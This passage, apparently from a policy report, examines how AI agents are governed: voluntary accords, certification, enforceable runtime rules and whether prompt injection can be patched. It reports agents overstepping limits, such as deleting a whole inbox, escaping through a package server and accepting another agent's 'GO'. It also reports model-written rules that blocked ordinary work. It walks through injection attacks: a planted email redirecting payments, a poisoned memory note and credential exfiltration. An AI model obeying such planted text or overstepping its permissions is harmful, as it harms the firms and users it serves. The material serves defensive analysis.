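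The accord creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that in June the president had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, and interprets the accord as a move in the opposite direction. It also describes a federal task force that must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of 4 October, or by the start of February 2027.

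On 3 December the White House and the companies added dates, quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have "minimum internal standards" for the controls, and it will aim for its board committee to meet to review compliance.

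The auditors will therefore arrive up to a month before the standards they are supposed to audit against. A larger problem is that the standards are "internal", so six companies may write six different minimums. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. An auditor could then truthfully certify that a company meets a weak standard, a problem the FRONTIER Act tries to solve with licensed verifiers. The companies could avoid it by adopting the October practices as their shared minimum, which would also make their audits comparable. They have promised to meet regularly to establish standards, and the accord allows that writing its measures into law may eventually make sense.

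### Contracts and insurance

A voluntary standard becomes binding on a company that signs a contract to follow it. Large customers already impose security terms on their suppliers, and the Observer article urges banks, hospitals and retailers to do the same for agents. It suggests that they require independent test results for the intended use, access to evidence after an incident, repairs when controls fail, and the right to suspend the agent until the repairs are made. The SC Media article on testing contracts proposes a further term. If an evaluator discovers that it misconfigured its test environment, it should be able to tell each past customer whether the fault affected that customer's tests.

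The federal government is an especially powerful customer. NIST's catalogue of security controls began as guidance, but federal contractors and companies that sell the government cloud services now have to apply it, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The October practices could become mandatory for these companies in the same way, without a new AI law. Congress could also write procurement terms itself, and a Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

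To price coverage, an insurer has to estimate how likely a customer is to suffer a loss, and a standard gives it something to measure. Insurers made multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) a condition of cyber coverage, and companies installed it to stay insured. Tenable's Bernard Montel expects insurers to require fixed limits on agents in the same way.

Customers and insurers have leverage only over suppliers that need them. A small vendor may need a bank's business and an insurer's policy, while a leading laboratory can afford to lose a customer or cover its own losses. Contracts also protect the parties that sign them, and Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI that covered the July test. Bystanders benefit indirectly, and only if a supplier applies the same controls to all its work. Customers may not push hard, since, as the Observer article concedes,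 every company has reasons to underreport its own incidents or accept a weak standard.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC published its standard, AIUC-1, in 2025, with input from companies including JPMorgan Chase and Microsoft. Its six headings are data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. It draws on frameworks including NIST's guide to managing AI risk and ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Those frameworks mainly concern management, and Schellman, an auditing firm, presents AIUC-1 as the technical complement that tests the agent itself.

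A company that wants the certificate first works with AIUC to close gaps in its policies and software. According to Schellman, AIUC then attacks the working system with realistic hostile scenarios, looking for invented facts, prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful output. Finally, an accredited auditor examines the test results, technical controls such as those visible in the code, and written policies. In Zeno.FM's podcast *AIUC-1*, recorded with AIUC and Schellman, the standard's makers estimate that the resulting report of about 100 pages replaces roughly 70% of the questions a buyer would otherwise send a vendor.

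Schellman was the first accredited auditor. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, lists the others as Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind. The British standards body BSI audits companies' operational controls for the scheme. The certified companies include UiPath, which sells software for automating office work. AIUC tested three UiPath products against more than 2,000 scenarios. State of AI reports that the certificate, dated March 2026, lasts 12 months, but UiPath has to repeat the technical tests every three months to keep it. Fieldguide (2026), whose agents help accountants carry out audits, announced its certificate in May. In February the voice-software company ElevenLabs became the first to hold an insurance policy based on the standard, according to Agent Insured EU.

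The repeated testing addresses a common complaint about yearly audits, that an agent may change the day after the auditor leaves. A company buying a procurement agent would still need to check which product, tools and model version the certificate covers, because a vendor could have a certificate for its invoice-reading agent but not for the agent that pays the invoices.

The scheme's independence is harder to assess. AIUC writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Outside auditors provide a check, and Schellman says it acts only as an assessor and never as a consultant, but the applicant still pays for its own assessment. Credit-rating agencies were paid in a similar way before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave high ratings to securities that later failed. AIUC replies that its insurance business gives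 it a reason to be strict, because claims against certified agents would cost it money. That incentive is real only if the policies are large enough, and the losses frequent enough, to outweigh the income from certificates. The first policy is less than a year old, so there is little claims history to show whether they are.

AIUC-1 also certifies the products that customers buy, so laboratories have no obvious reason to submit unreleased models that they are still testing. Most of the 2026 disclosures began with tests of such models. The October federal practices cover those tests but come with no certificate, approved auditors or insurance. Supporters of standards would need to combine the two, for example by accrediting auditors to check laboratories against the federal practices.

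### When competitors write the rules

The people who know most about frontier agents work for a few companies, so any useful standard will rely on them. The members of the NIST task group that commented on the October practices specialise in agents' abilities, monitoring and containment, and the accord leaves its signatories to set standards together. In June the Frontier Model Forum, which represents large developers, published its own account of good practice. It describes security as a responsibility shared by developers, toolmakers, users and the firms that deploy agents, and stresses that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user grants. This is true of many accidents, but a standard based on that view could move costs from developers to their customers.

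Wider participation helps. NIST's workshop included civil society groups, and PACT AI, a coalition of insurers, technical experts and companies that use agents, was founded in the summer of 2026 to promote independent verification. Its members include the National Retail Federation and two large health systems. Buyers have reason to resist rules that push the costs onto them, but less reason to speak for bystanders.

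Cooperation among competitors also creates legal risk. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

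Some agreements between laboratories carry more antitrust risk than others. If the laboratories agreed to keep hacking tests off the open internet, customers would still receive competing products. An agreement to delay every new model until a certain date would be much closer to the restrictions on output that antitrust law exists to prevent. Companies can also share information about failures without agreeing on what to sell. Banks have pooled anonymous records of operational losses since 2002 through ORX, an association they own, and its database now holds more than a million events.

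Antitrust law can also protect standards from capture. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), steel producers had packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to keep plastic conduit out of its electrical code. The US Supreme Court refused to treat this as lobbying exempt from antitrust law. A start-up whose rivals wrote a containment standard to exclude it could rely on the same principle. Laboratories face less antitrust risk when a public agency such as NIST publishes the standard and each company decides separately whether to follow it, but then only customers, insurers and the fear of a lawsuit push them to do so.

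## The case for behaviour rules that software can enforce

An instruction to an agent is text for the model to process, and the model can lose it. *Uncovering Security Threats and Architecting Defenses in Autonomous Agents* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who told an OpenClaw agent not to delete any emails. While working through a very long thread, the agent ran out of room in its context and automatically compressed the older part. The compression dropped the instruction, and the agent deleted the entire inbox.

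Supporters of formal behavioural specifications would put that rule in a separate program between the model and the mail server. Even if the model lost the rule or followed a planted message, the program would block the delete command. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) argues for a similar shift, from patching individual vulnerabilities to building limits into an agent's design.

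### What a specification contains

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) adapts design by contract, an older idea from software engineering in which programmers state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code guarantees in return. A contract for an agent has four parts.

Preconditions must hold before the agent starts. The procurement agent, for example, might need a list of approved payees that the finance team has confirmed that week. Invariants, such as a $20,000 cap on the day's payments, must hold at every step. Limits on single actions might require each payment to go to an account on the list. Recovery steps set out what happens when a rule is broken, such as asking the model to correct itself or calling a person.

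Bhardwaj divides invariants and action limits into hard rules, which the agent must never break, and soft rules, which it may break briefly if it recovers. An agent satisfies a contract with parameters p, δ and k if it meets two conditions, each with probability at least p. It must follow all the hard rules at every step, and whenever the share of soft rules it follows falls below 1 − δ, it must bring that share back to at least 1 − δ within k steps.

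Recovery can make a large difference over a long task. If an agent complies at each step with probability 0.99, its chance of complying for 100 steps in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If a recovery step repairs 95% of breaches, the chance that every breach is repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05, or 95%. This calculation assumes that steps fail independently, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably fail repeatedly. It also assumes that breaches can be repaired. A firm can apologise for an unprofessional email, but it may never recover a payment to a thief, so a rule about payments has to stop a forbidden payment before it is made.

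Some rules depend on what has already happened. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) handles these with three tests on an agent's history: whether something was true at the last relevant event, whether an event has ever occurred, and whether a condition has held continuously since some event. A rule that applies once an agent has read an outsider's email needs the second test.

### Four payments and a fifth

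Suppose the finance team writes three rules for the procurement agent. It may pay out no more than $20,000 a day. It may pay only accounts on the approved list. Once it has read any text from outside the firm, a person must approve each later payment in that session.

When the agent proposes to pay an amount m to an account x, the checking program looks up two facts in its own records: s, the total already paid that day, and u, which is true if the agent has read outside text during the session. It allows the payment only if

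s + m ≤ 20,000, and x is on the list, and (u is false, or a person has approved this payment).

The model supplies m and x but not s or u. If the agent writes that a manager has already agreed, the program ignores the claim.

The agent begins the day by paying the cleaning firm. It then opens an email from the laptop supplier with an invoice for forty laptops at $400 each. The email also asks for $2,000 for express delivery, which nobody ordered, and says the supplier's bank account has changed.

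| Proposed payment | Day's total if paid | Account on the list? | Outside text read? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 to the cleaning firm | $3,000 | Yes | No | Paid |
| $16,000 to the "new" account in the email | $19,000 | No | Yes | Blocked |
| $18,000 to the supplier's usual account | $21,000 | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
| $16,000 to the supplier's usual account | $19,000 | Yes | Yes | Held until a person approves |

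The list stops the second payment and the cap stops the third. Splitting the third into smaller payments would not avoid the cap, because it applies to the running total. A person approving the fourth would see a known supplier and an amount that matches the order.

Suppose the agent also read an email that day in which the cleaning firm said its monthly fee had risen to $4,500. Nobody had agreed to the increase, but the agent saved the figure in its long-term memory. A month later, in a new session, it reads its own note and pays $4,500. The total is below the cap, the account is on the list, and the agent has read nothing from outside during this session, so the payment goes through without anyone seeing it.

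The finance team could close this gap by treating any note based on an outside email as outside text. But an agent that deals with suppliers all day would soon have such notes in almost every session, and staff would have to approve nearly every payment. They might then stop reading the approval requests carefully.

### Testing, enforcement and proof

Supporters of formal rules make claims of three different strengths.

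Testing gives the weakest assurance. A developer runs the agent many times and counts the failures. *AgentAssay* (2026) treats a pass as a statistical result, a lower limit on the agent's true success rate at a stated level of confidence. If 300 runs produced no bad payment, the developer could be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that makes 1,000 payments a day could still make several bad ones. The figure also holds only for situations like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones.

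With runtime enforcement, the claim no longer depends on how the model behaves, but it still depends on the checker's information. If every payment passes through the checker, the agent can't pay an unlisted account, however badly it reasons. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) makes the dependence on information explicit by splitting each contract into an assumption and a guarantee. For example, if a policy service correctly reports what a customer may receive, the agent will issue refunds only within that limit, but the guarantee no longer applies if the service is wrong.

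Proof covers cases that nobody has tested, and the proof for the spending cap is short. The day's total starts at zero, and the checker allows a payment only if the new total is no more than $20,000. The total therefore stays within the cap after any number of payments, in any order.

The proof assumes that the checker handles payments one at a time. If two requests for $16,000 arrive together and the checker checks each against a total of zero, both pass and the firm pays $32,000. LeanGuard deals with a related problem by recording an approved call before the tool runs, so that an agent can't repeat a one-time operation before the first result is known.

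Sankar and colleagues wrote LeanGuard in Lean 4, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs, and proved that it allows a call only when the written rules permit it. *Tether* (2026) presents a method for checking whether the rules themselves are good enough. The method states broader properties that the rules should protect, then either proves that no sequence of permitted actions of any length can violate them or finds a sequence that does. It proved seven such properties for the policy in the paper's experiments.

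Neither proof covers the model. A proof also cannot show that $20,000 was a sensible cap or that the finance team put the right accounts on the list.

### What the experiments found

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One rule watches for bank transfers, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a substitute action or tell the model to reconsider. The researchers tested the rules on agents that write code, control a household robot or drive a car.

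CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to defeat prompt injection. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes how it splits the work between a planner model, which decides what to do without ever seeing the results of tool calls, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but makes no decisions. If the firm asks CaMeL to pay the laptop invoice, the planner might write a short program that finds the email, has the second model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. A sentence in the email such as "pay this other account too" can't add a step to that program. The email can still supply a false account number, but according to *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), CaMeL checks the origin of the data each time it calls a tool.

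Other systems differ mainly in where their rules come from. Progent has a language model write rules for each user request. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) has a model turn a company's written policy into a fixed set of rules, which other software then checks. It produced three rules from a bank's policy. The agent may pay only people named by the user or listed in the transaction history, may take a password only from the account holder, and may change only what the user asked it to change.

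Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, as many researchers in this field do. It sets the agent everyday tasks in simulated settings, including a bank account, and hides attackers' instructions in the text the agent reads. Sankar and colleagues used DTap, a similar test that also includes attacks where the user gives the harmful instruction directly. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for the agent without the rules.

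| System | Setting | Unsafe outcomes | Useful tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | Household robot, ten kinds of hazard | Up to 79%, depending on the hazard, to 0% | 58.6% to 54.3% |
| CaMeL | AgentDojo, main configuration | Zero successful attacks for some models | 84% to 77% |
| Progent | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% to 5.6% | 79.2% to 62.5% |
| NOMOS | AgentDojo banking | 46.5% to 0% | 79.2% to 70.8% |
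| LeanGuard | DTap, direct attacks | 57.9% to 5.9% | 53.1% to 12.5% |

Checking the rules adds little delay. AgentSpec's checks took one to three milliseconds in runs that lasted about 10 to 25 seconds, and NOMOS took about three microseconds per decision. Methods that consult a second model are slower. When Yu and colleagues replaced their rules with a language model that read the whole conversation before each change, the runs took 74% longer. CaMeL also needs extra model calls.

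AgentSpec's best-known result, that it stopped over 90% of unsafe code, needs qualifying. The researchers gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, and the agent tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these, or 79%. The share exceeds 90% only if two categories are excluded because the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks. They also acted as the human reviewer, and let 58 of the flagged programs run because they judged them harmless.

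The Progent figures come from Yu and colleagues, who built a competing system and tested both with a small, freely downloadable model. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) reports that Progent's own evaluation used GPT-4o on all of AgentDojo, where successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and completed tasks fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. CaMeL's effect on task completion also depends on the model. Yu and colleagues report losses of 3 to 32 percentage points across the six configurations that CaMeL's designers tested.

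Agents completed fewer tasks with LeanGuard mostly because of how Sankar and colleagues set up the test. The agents could read the customer's own records and public data but had no permission to change anything, so most tasks that required a change failed. They completed as many telecom tasks as before, because those required no changes. On a separate set of customer-service tasks with a fuller set of rules, LeanGuard blocked every forbidden call, and completion fell only from 72.7% to 70.9% when the agent received a message identifying the rule it had broken.

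Agents sometimes complete more tasks when software enforces the rules. On airline customer-service tasks, Yu and colleagues found that enforcement cut the share of booking changes that broke the airline's policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, while the share of tasks completed rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) explains a similar gain. An agent that makes a forbidden change can spoil the booking without noticing, which makes the task impossible to complete. If the software refuses the change, the agent can try something else.

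Bhardwaj's own experiment is harder to interpret. Seven models acted as financial advisers in 420 conversations, half with a contract and half without. They followed the hard rules 97.3% of the time with a contract and 96.1% without. The checks took less than 10 milliseconds per action. Bhardwaj did not measure how many users got the help they had asked for. The main finding was that contracts revealed about six breaches of soft rules per conversation that would otherwise have gone unseen. But when Bhardwaj ran the same checks on the conversations without contracts, they found only 0.1 breaches per conversation. If both counts are accurate, the agents with contracts broke more soft rules.

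### Gaps in the rules

Critics object that rules stop only what their writers foresaw. Yu and colleagues found a case like the cleaning firm's fee in tests on a simulated bank account. In 8 of 288 attacks, the agent made a payment that the attacker had prompted, and the rules permitted it because the recipient was already in the transaction history. With another model, the same gap let through $41,250 in 11 of 140 attacks, most of it in four payments of $10,000. The benchmark did not count these attacks as successful because none of the money reached the attackers' own accounts.

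*Bounded Agents* (2026) inserted an attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run to simulate a model under the attacker's complete control. Its enforcement software let 18 of 609 attacks succeed, four of them because the policy had no rule for a particular combination of actions.

Supporters reply that a checker can refuse by default. LeanGuard denies any call that no rule explicitly permits, or that it lacks the information to check. A forgotten rule then causes a refusal instead of a theft, although refusals also reduce the work an agent can do.

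They also point out that the number of rules does not have to grow with the number of attacks. The attackers' nine goals in the banking tests involved different stories and wording, but seven of them depended on whether the user had named the recipient. One rule about recipients can therefore cover attacks that nobody has written yet.

That same rule caused most of the refusals of legitimate work. One user asked the agent to pay a bill whose account number appeared only in the bill itself, and the rule blocked the payment because it could not distinguish a real bill from a forged one. In a workplace chat setting, a stricter version of the rules stopped every attack that had got through before, but cut the share of tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that formal rules were triggered in 19 of 24 harmless banking runs. Rules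 about origin work badly for any agent that has to learn from documents what to do next.

### Who writes them

LeanGuard's customer-service experiments needed 45 rules for 43 tools. For DTap, the researchers also had to describe and review the effects of 199 tools. *Tether* concedes that writing a realistic policy can be tedious and error-prone.

A language model can help write these rules, but it makes mistakes that the software then enforces. When Wang and colleagues asked OpenAI's o1 model to write AgentSpec rules for code, the rules caught 87% of risky programs. They missed some because they protected only the configuration files named in the examples. When writing rules for a robot, the model turned a guideline about pouring liquids safely into a ban on all pouring, including watering plants.

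Yu and colleagues found that the instruction to identify the customer before doing anything else had become a rule that blocked the two tools that identify customers, so no conversation could proceed. When they removed their automatic checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. The checks need no further model because they only compare each rule with a list of the tools and the inputs each one accepts.

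But a well-formed rule can still misstate the policy. A telecom company's policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, and the model wrote a rule that banned payment requests whenever a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by replaying earlier conversations, in which the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in tasks the agent had completed successfully.

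Another risk is that attackers may be able to influence rules that a model writes while the agent is working. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) compared ideal rules with rules that a model selected for each task. Attackers who adapted to the defence never got past the ideal rules, but they got past the model's rules in around 10% of banking scenarios. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) avoids the problem by requiring people to set the policy before the agent starts, but those rules can't adapt to an unexpected task. It describes reliably generating rules for each task as an open problem.

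### Flaws in the enforcing software

A rule works only if the software checks every action that could break it. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) reports a system with a rule about where agents could store records. Three tools, which created, copied or summarised records, could store them without triggering the check. The researchers had found each gap by accident, so they added a test that tries to misplace a record with every tool that can store one and checks that each attempt is refused. A firm could test its payment agent the same way, by trying to pay an unlisted account through the refund tool and the tool that edits scheduled payments.

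The checker may also inspect the wrong thing. *ActPlane* (2026) notes that most systems inspect the agent's request to use a tool, but not what the tool does while running. If the agent asks to run a script, the checker receives the script's name but does not detect the network connection the script opens. Controls in the operating system can catch this, but they cover files and connections, not payments, and they return error messages that confuse the agent. The July agents escaped through a package server they were allowed to use, so a checker that approved each request to that server might have detected nothing wrong.

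LeanGuard's proof rules out mistakes in how the checker applies the rules, but Sankar and colleagues state that the guarantee holds only if the checker has accurate information and every call that matters passes through it. *Agentao* (2026), which enforces permissions without proof, says that its enforcement also depends on correct settings, accurate tool descriptions and the underlying operating system. These are ordinary engineering problems that a firm can keep testing for. A checker is also far smaller than a language model, which makes it easier to inspect.

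### Harm, and documents that shape training

A program can compare an account number with a list, but it can't look up whether an action is harmful, unfair or unprofessional, so rule writers substitute something measurable. AgentSpec's rule against damage from spilled liquids, for example, relies on a list of objects that can safely get wet. This approach works when the list is good but fails in cases such as a model-written rule that did not classify a kettle full of wine as unsafe to put on the stove.

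Some systems ask another language model to judge the vague terms. Bhardwaj did so for rules about tone and the quality of financial advice, but a model's opinion is not a guarantee. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), a small model that screened the agent's actions reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 AgentDojo runs, but only by holding up 78% of the agent's calls.

A judge may also fail on the same tasks as the agent. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks in which either failed. If an agent and its checker each fail on 10% of tasks, both would fail on 1% of tasks if their failures were unrelated, but on about 9.5% with that much overlap. The overlap was smaller when the two agents used different models.

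AI companies deal with vague terms through training. Anthropic uses *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), which sets out how its Claude models should behave and why, to train them. The document keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) instead uses "constitution" to mean a set of rules that an agent's owner signs and a program enforces.

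A document like Anthropic's constitution can cover situations that no rule anticipated. A model trained to look after its user's interests might question why the cleaning firm's fee had risen by half, even though the payment passed all three of the finance team's rules. But no program can read the constitution and decide whether a particular action complied with it. Anthropic can test a model against it, but that gives the weakest of the three kinds of evidence. The constitution also can't contain one firm's list of suppliers or its $20,000 cap. The firm would have to add them to the agent's instructions, which the model can lose, as happened in the case of the deleted inbox.

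Enforcement adds less when training has already worked well. In Bhardwaj's experiment, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini broke no hard rules with or without a contract. Mistral Large 3, the weakest of the seven on this measure, improved from 83.8% to 88.2% with one. Those conversations were friendly, but in the banking tests the agent was under attack, and without rules it gave the attackers what they wanted nearly half the time.

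## Whether agent flaws can be fixed one at a time

Patching works best when engineers can fix flaws one at a time until few remain. Many of an agent's flaws can be fixed this way, such as a shared password, a missing check or an open network connection. Critics of patching argue that the most serious weakness, an agent's tendency to follow instructions planted by an attacker, comes from how language models work. If they are right, repairs can make hijacks rarer but can't end them. There is a similar dispute about agents that exceed their tasks when no attacker is involved.

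### Why prompt injection resists patching

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Many websites used to build database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor had typed, so a visitor who typed part of a command could make the database run it. Programmers can now use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. The database never treats the text as a command, whatever it contains, so this one fix stops every version of the attack.

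A language model has no separate channel for instructions, since it reads the firm's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text. Developers can train a model to give the firm's instructions priority, label outside text as data, or scan for suspicious content. David C argues that these methods try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that lacks one, so they make an attack less likely without ruling it out. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can keep rewording the same instruction.

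David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with wide powers that someone with fewer powers tricks into acting for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C thinks a language model will always be open to such tricks, so developers should limit what a trick can achieve. One rule is to reduce an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, so an agent reading email from strangers would have no more power over the firm's systems than a stranger has. The finance team's rule that a person must approve payments once the agent has read outside text is a milder version of this. If a firm can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C says a language model may be the wrong tool.

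The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its five partner agencies, including the UK centre, also warn that agents inherit the vulnerabilities of the language models inside them. Each tool, data source and memory gives attackers another way in. But the agencies want firms to handle these risks within their existing cyber security programmes, since an agent is still software running on ordinary computers.

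Even though SQL injection can be fully fixed, attacks peaked around 2010, more than a decade after they first appeared, and websites improved only after many breaches. David C fears a similar wave as firms build language models into most of their software.

### Success rates against hijackers

Successful attacks can become rare even when a flaw cannot be fully fixed. Anthropic has published success rates for prompt injection against several Claude models. It tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts per environment. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

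| Model | Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Web browser | 8.0% against the model alone, 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | None in 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% with one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts |
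| Opus 5 | The same general test | 2.0% after 15 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Web browser | None in 129 scenarios |

Later models have kept or extended these gains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the most robust Claude model so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test. But in tests without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. Training that helps against prompt injection therefore doesn't guarantee progress against malicious users.

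The figures for Opus 4.6 differ so much between settings that no single number describes a model's resistance. A firm would need the rate for the kind of work its own agent does. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 independent scenarios, but with a test that small, the true success rate for scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI reported in July that its latest models had "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests, meaning the tests had become too easy to measure further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how the company trained a model to attack its other models, so that it could find and fix weaknesses before wider release. This is a systematic form of patching, but according to The Decoder, OpenAI had conceded the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

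### OpenClaw's first months

OpenClaw is a free program that runs an agent on a user's own computer and connects it to files, a web browser, email and messaging apps. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software engineer, launched it in late 2025. Wang and colleagues report that it soon had more than 330,000 stars, a kind of bookmark, on the code-hosting site GitHub.

Security firms found problems with OpenClaw almost at once. Bitsight saw the number of installations that anyone on the internet could reach rise from about 1,000 to more than 30,000 in two weeks, VentureBeat reported in March 2026. At 22% of Token Security's customers, employees were running OpenClaw without approval. An installation can hold its owner's credentials and run commands, so an outsider who takes control of it may gain those credentials and the ability to run commands.

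Some of the flaws were conventional. Ying and colleagues describe one, publicly listed as CVE-2026-25253, in which clicking a malicious link made the victim's browser send an access token to the attacker, who could then run commands on the victim's machine. VentureBeat warned that versions before 2026.2.25 were open to remote takeover, which implies that updating fixed that vulnerability.

Many of the add-ons were dangerous too. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, in early February and 824 by the middle of the month. By then ClawHub held about 10,700 skills, so nearly 8% were malicious. Some posed as cryptocurrency trading tools and installed a program that stole passwords and crypto wallets. The study that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills found a much lower share, about 2%, so the result depends heavily on which skills researchers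 examine and when.

A larger group of skills had flaws but were not necessarily malicious. Snyk found security flaws in 36% of ClawHub's skills. Wang and colleagues cite a Cisco study that found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills.

### What patching closed

Six teams released defensive tools within 14 days. OpenClaw and the malware-scanning service VirusTotal began scanning every skill on ClawHub and blocking known malicious ones. ClawSec monitored an agent's important files for changes and restricted its network connections, while Cisco released a scanner for skills. The other three teams redesigned the program rather than repairing it. IronClaw and Carapace rewrote it with stricter defaults, and NanoClaw cut it to roughly 500 lines that a person could read. In IronClaw, untrusted tools start with no permissions and never handle the user's credentials.

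According to VentureBeat, three weaknesses remained after this work. First, an agent that obeys a planted instruction can send credentials to an attacker over a permitted connection, using its own valid token, and security software will record this as a normal event. Second, a planted instruction can spread between agents that share context, or sit in one agent's memory for weeks before it takes effect. Third, agents accept work from one another without checking who is asking. OpenAI's agents had a similar weakness in July, when one treated another's "GO" as authorisation.

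Jamieson O'Reilly, OpenClaw's security adviser, told VentureBeat that better isolation could considerably reduce two of these weaknesses. He said the spread of planted instructions between agents was harder to fix because it would take deep changes to how agents handle memory and untrusted text. O'Reilly has also proposed that every skill declare what it needs access to before it runs, as mobile apps do.

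Two weeks is a short trial, and work on the project continued. Steinberger reported on the OpenClaw blog that the project received 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. It published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, 95 were invalid. The genuine flaws included faulty authentication, confused permissions, ways around the sandbox, and mistakes in how the program asked for users' approval. Some repairs removed features that ordinary users had liked.

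Steinberger's team also changed the design, moving functions out of the core program into optional plugins so that a compromised component would have fewer ways to reach users. The model increasingly reads references to passwords instead of the passwords themselves. Users can also run OpenAI's models inside the Codex harness, which can check each action before it happens.

Steinberger says the number of incoming reports fell significantly over these months. The drop could mean that the project was running out of flaws to fix, but it could also be due to the project's security policy, which defines expected behaviour and which maintainers use to close reports about that behaviour. OpenClaw assumes one trusted person per agent, and anyone else who can use the agent can use its tools. Steinberger calls this "the design, not a hidden auth bug".

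This was part of Steinberger's reply to *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. The researchers switched off the guardrails and ran the agents without sandboxes, so Steinberger fairly objects that the results don't represent what users get by default. But an agent with a single trusted owner still reads strangers' email, and the policy doesn't stop it from obeying what it reads. Steinberger also has a stake in the argument, as OpenClaw's founder and the head of a team at OpenAI, which supports the project.

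The ClawHub marketplace needs continuous work. In one month the project closed more than 700 moderation cases, and around 460 of them were appeals from authors whose skills the scanner had wrongly flagged. Making a scanner more sensitive is likely to bring more such appeals.

### The argument for redesign

Li and colleagues call agents like OpenClaw "insecure by default" because they read untrusted content, carry on with tasks by themselves, accept extensions, and have access to files and credentials. Developers could manage any one of these properties alone, but together they let a sentence planted in untrusted content trigger a real action. The combination is also much of what makes the agents useful.

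Ying and colleagues add that an attack can consist entirely of permitted steps. An agent that reads a private key, compresses the file and posts it to a website has used three ordinary tools, each for something users often want. None of the tools has a bug to fix. Ying and colleagues instead propose software that checks the whole plan before it runs, confines each tool to a short-lived isolated environment, and compares the agent's stated reasoning with what the computer is doing.

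Li and colleagues list 30 programs similar to OpenClaw, written in at least eight programming languages. Fixing OpenClaw's code doesn't protect the users of those programs, but their developers could adopt the same design principles.

Neither group has shown its design works. Li and colleagues offer a framework without experiments, and Ying and colleagues describe theirs as theoretical, though they have started to build it. The experiments with enforced rules in the previous section provide better support, although several of those systems also reduced how much useful work agents completed.

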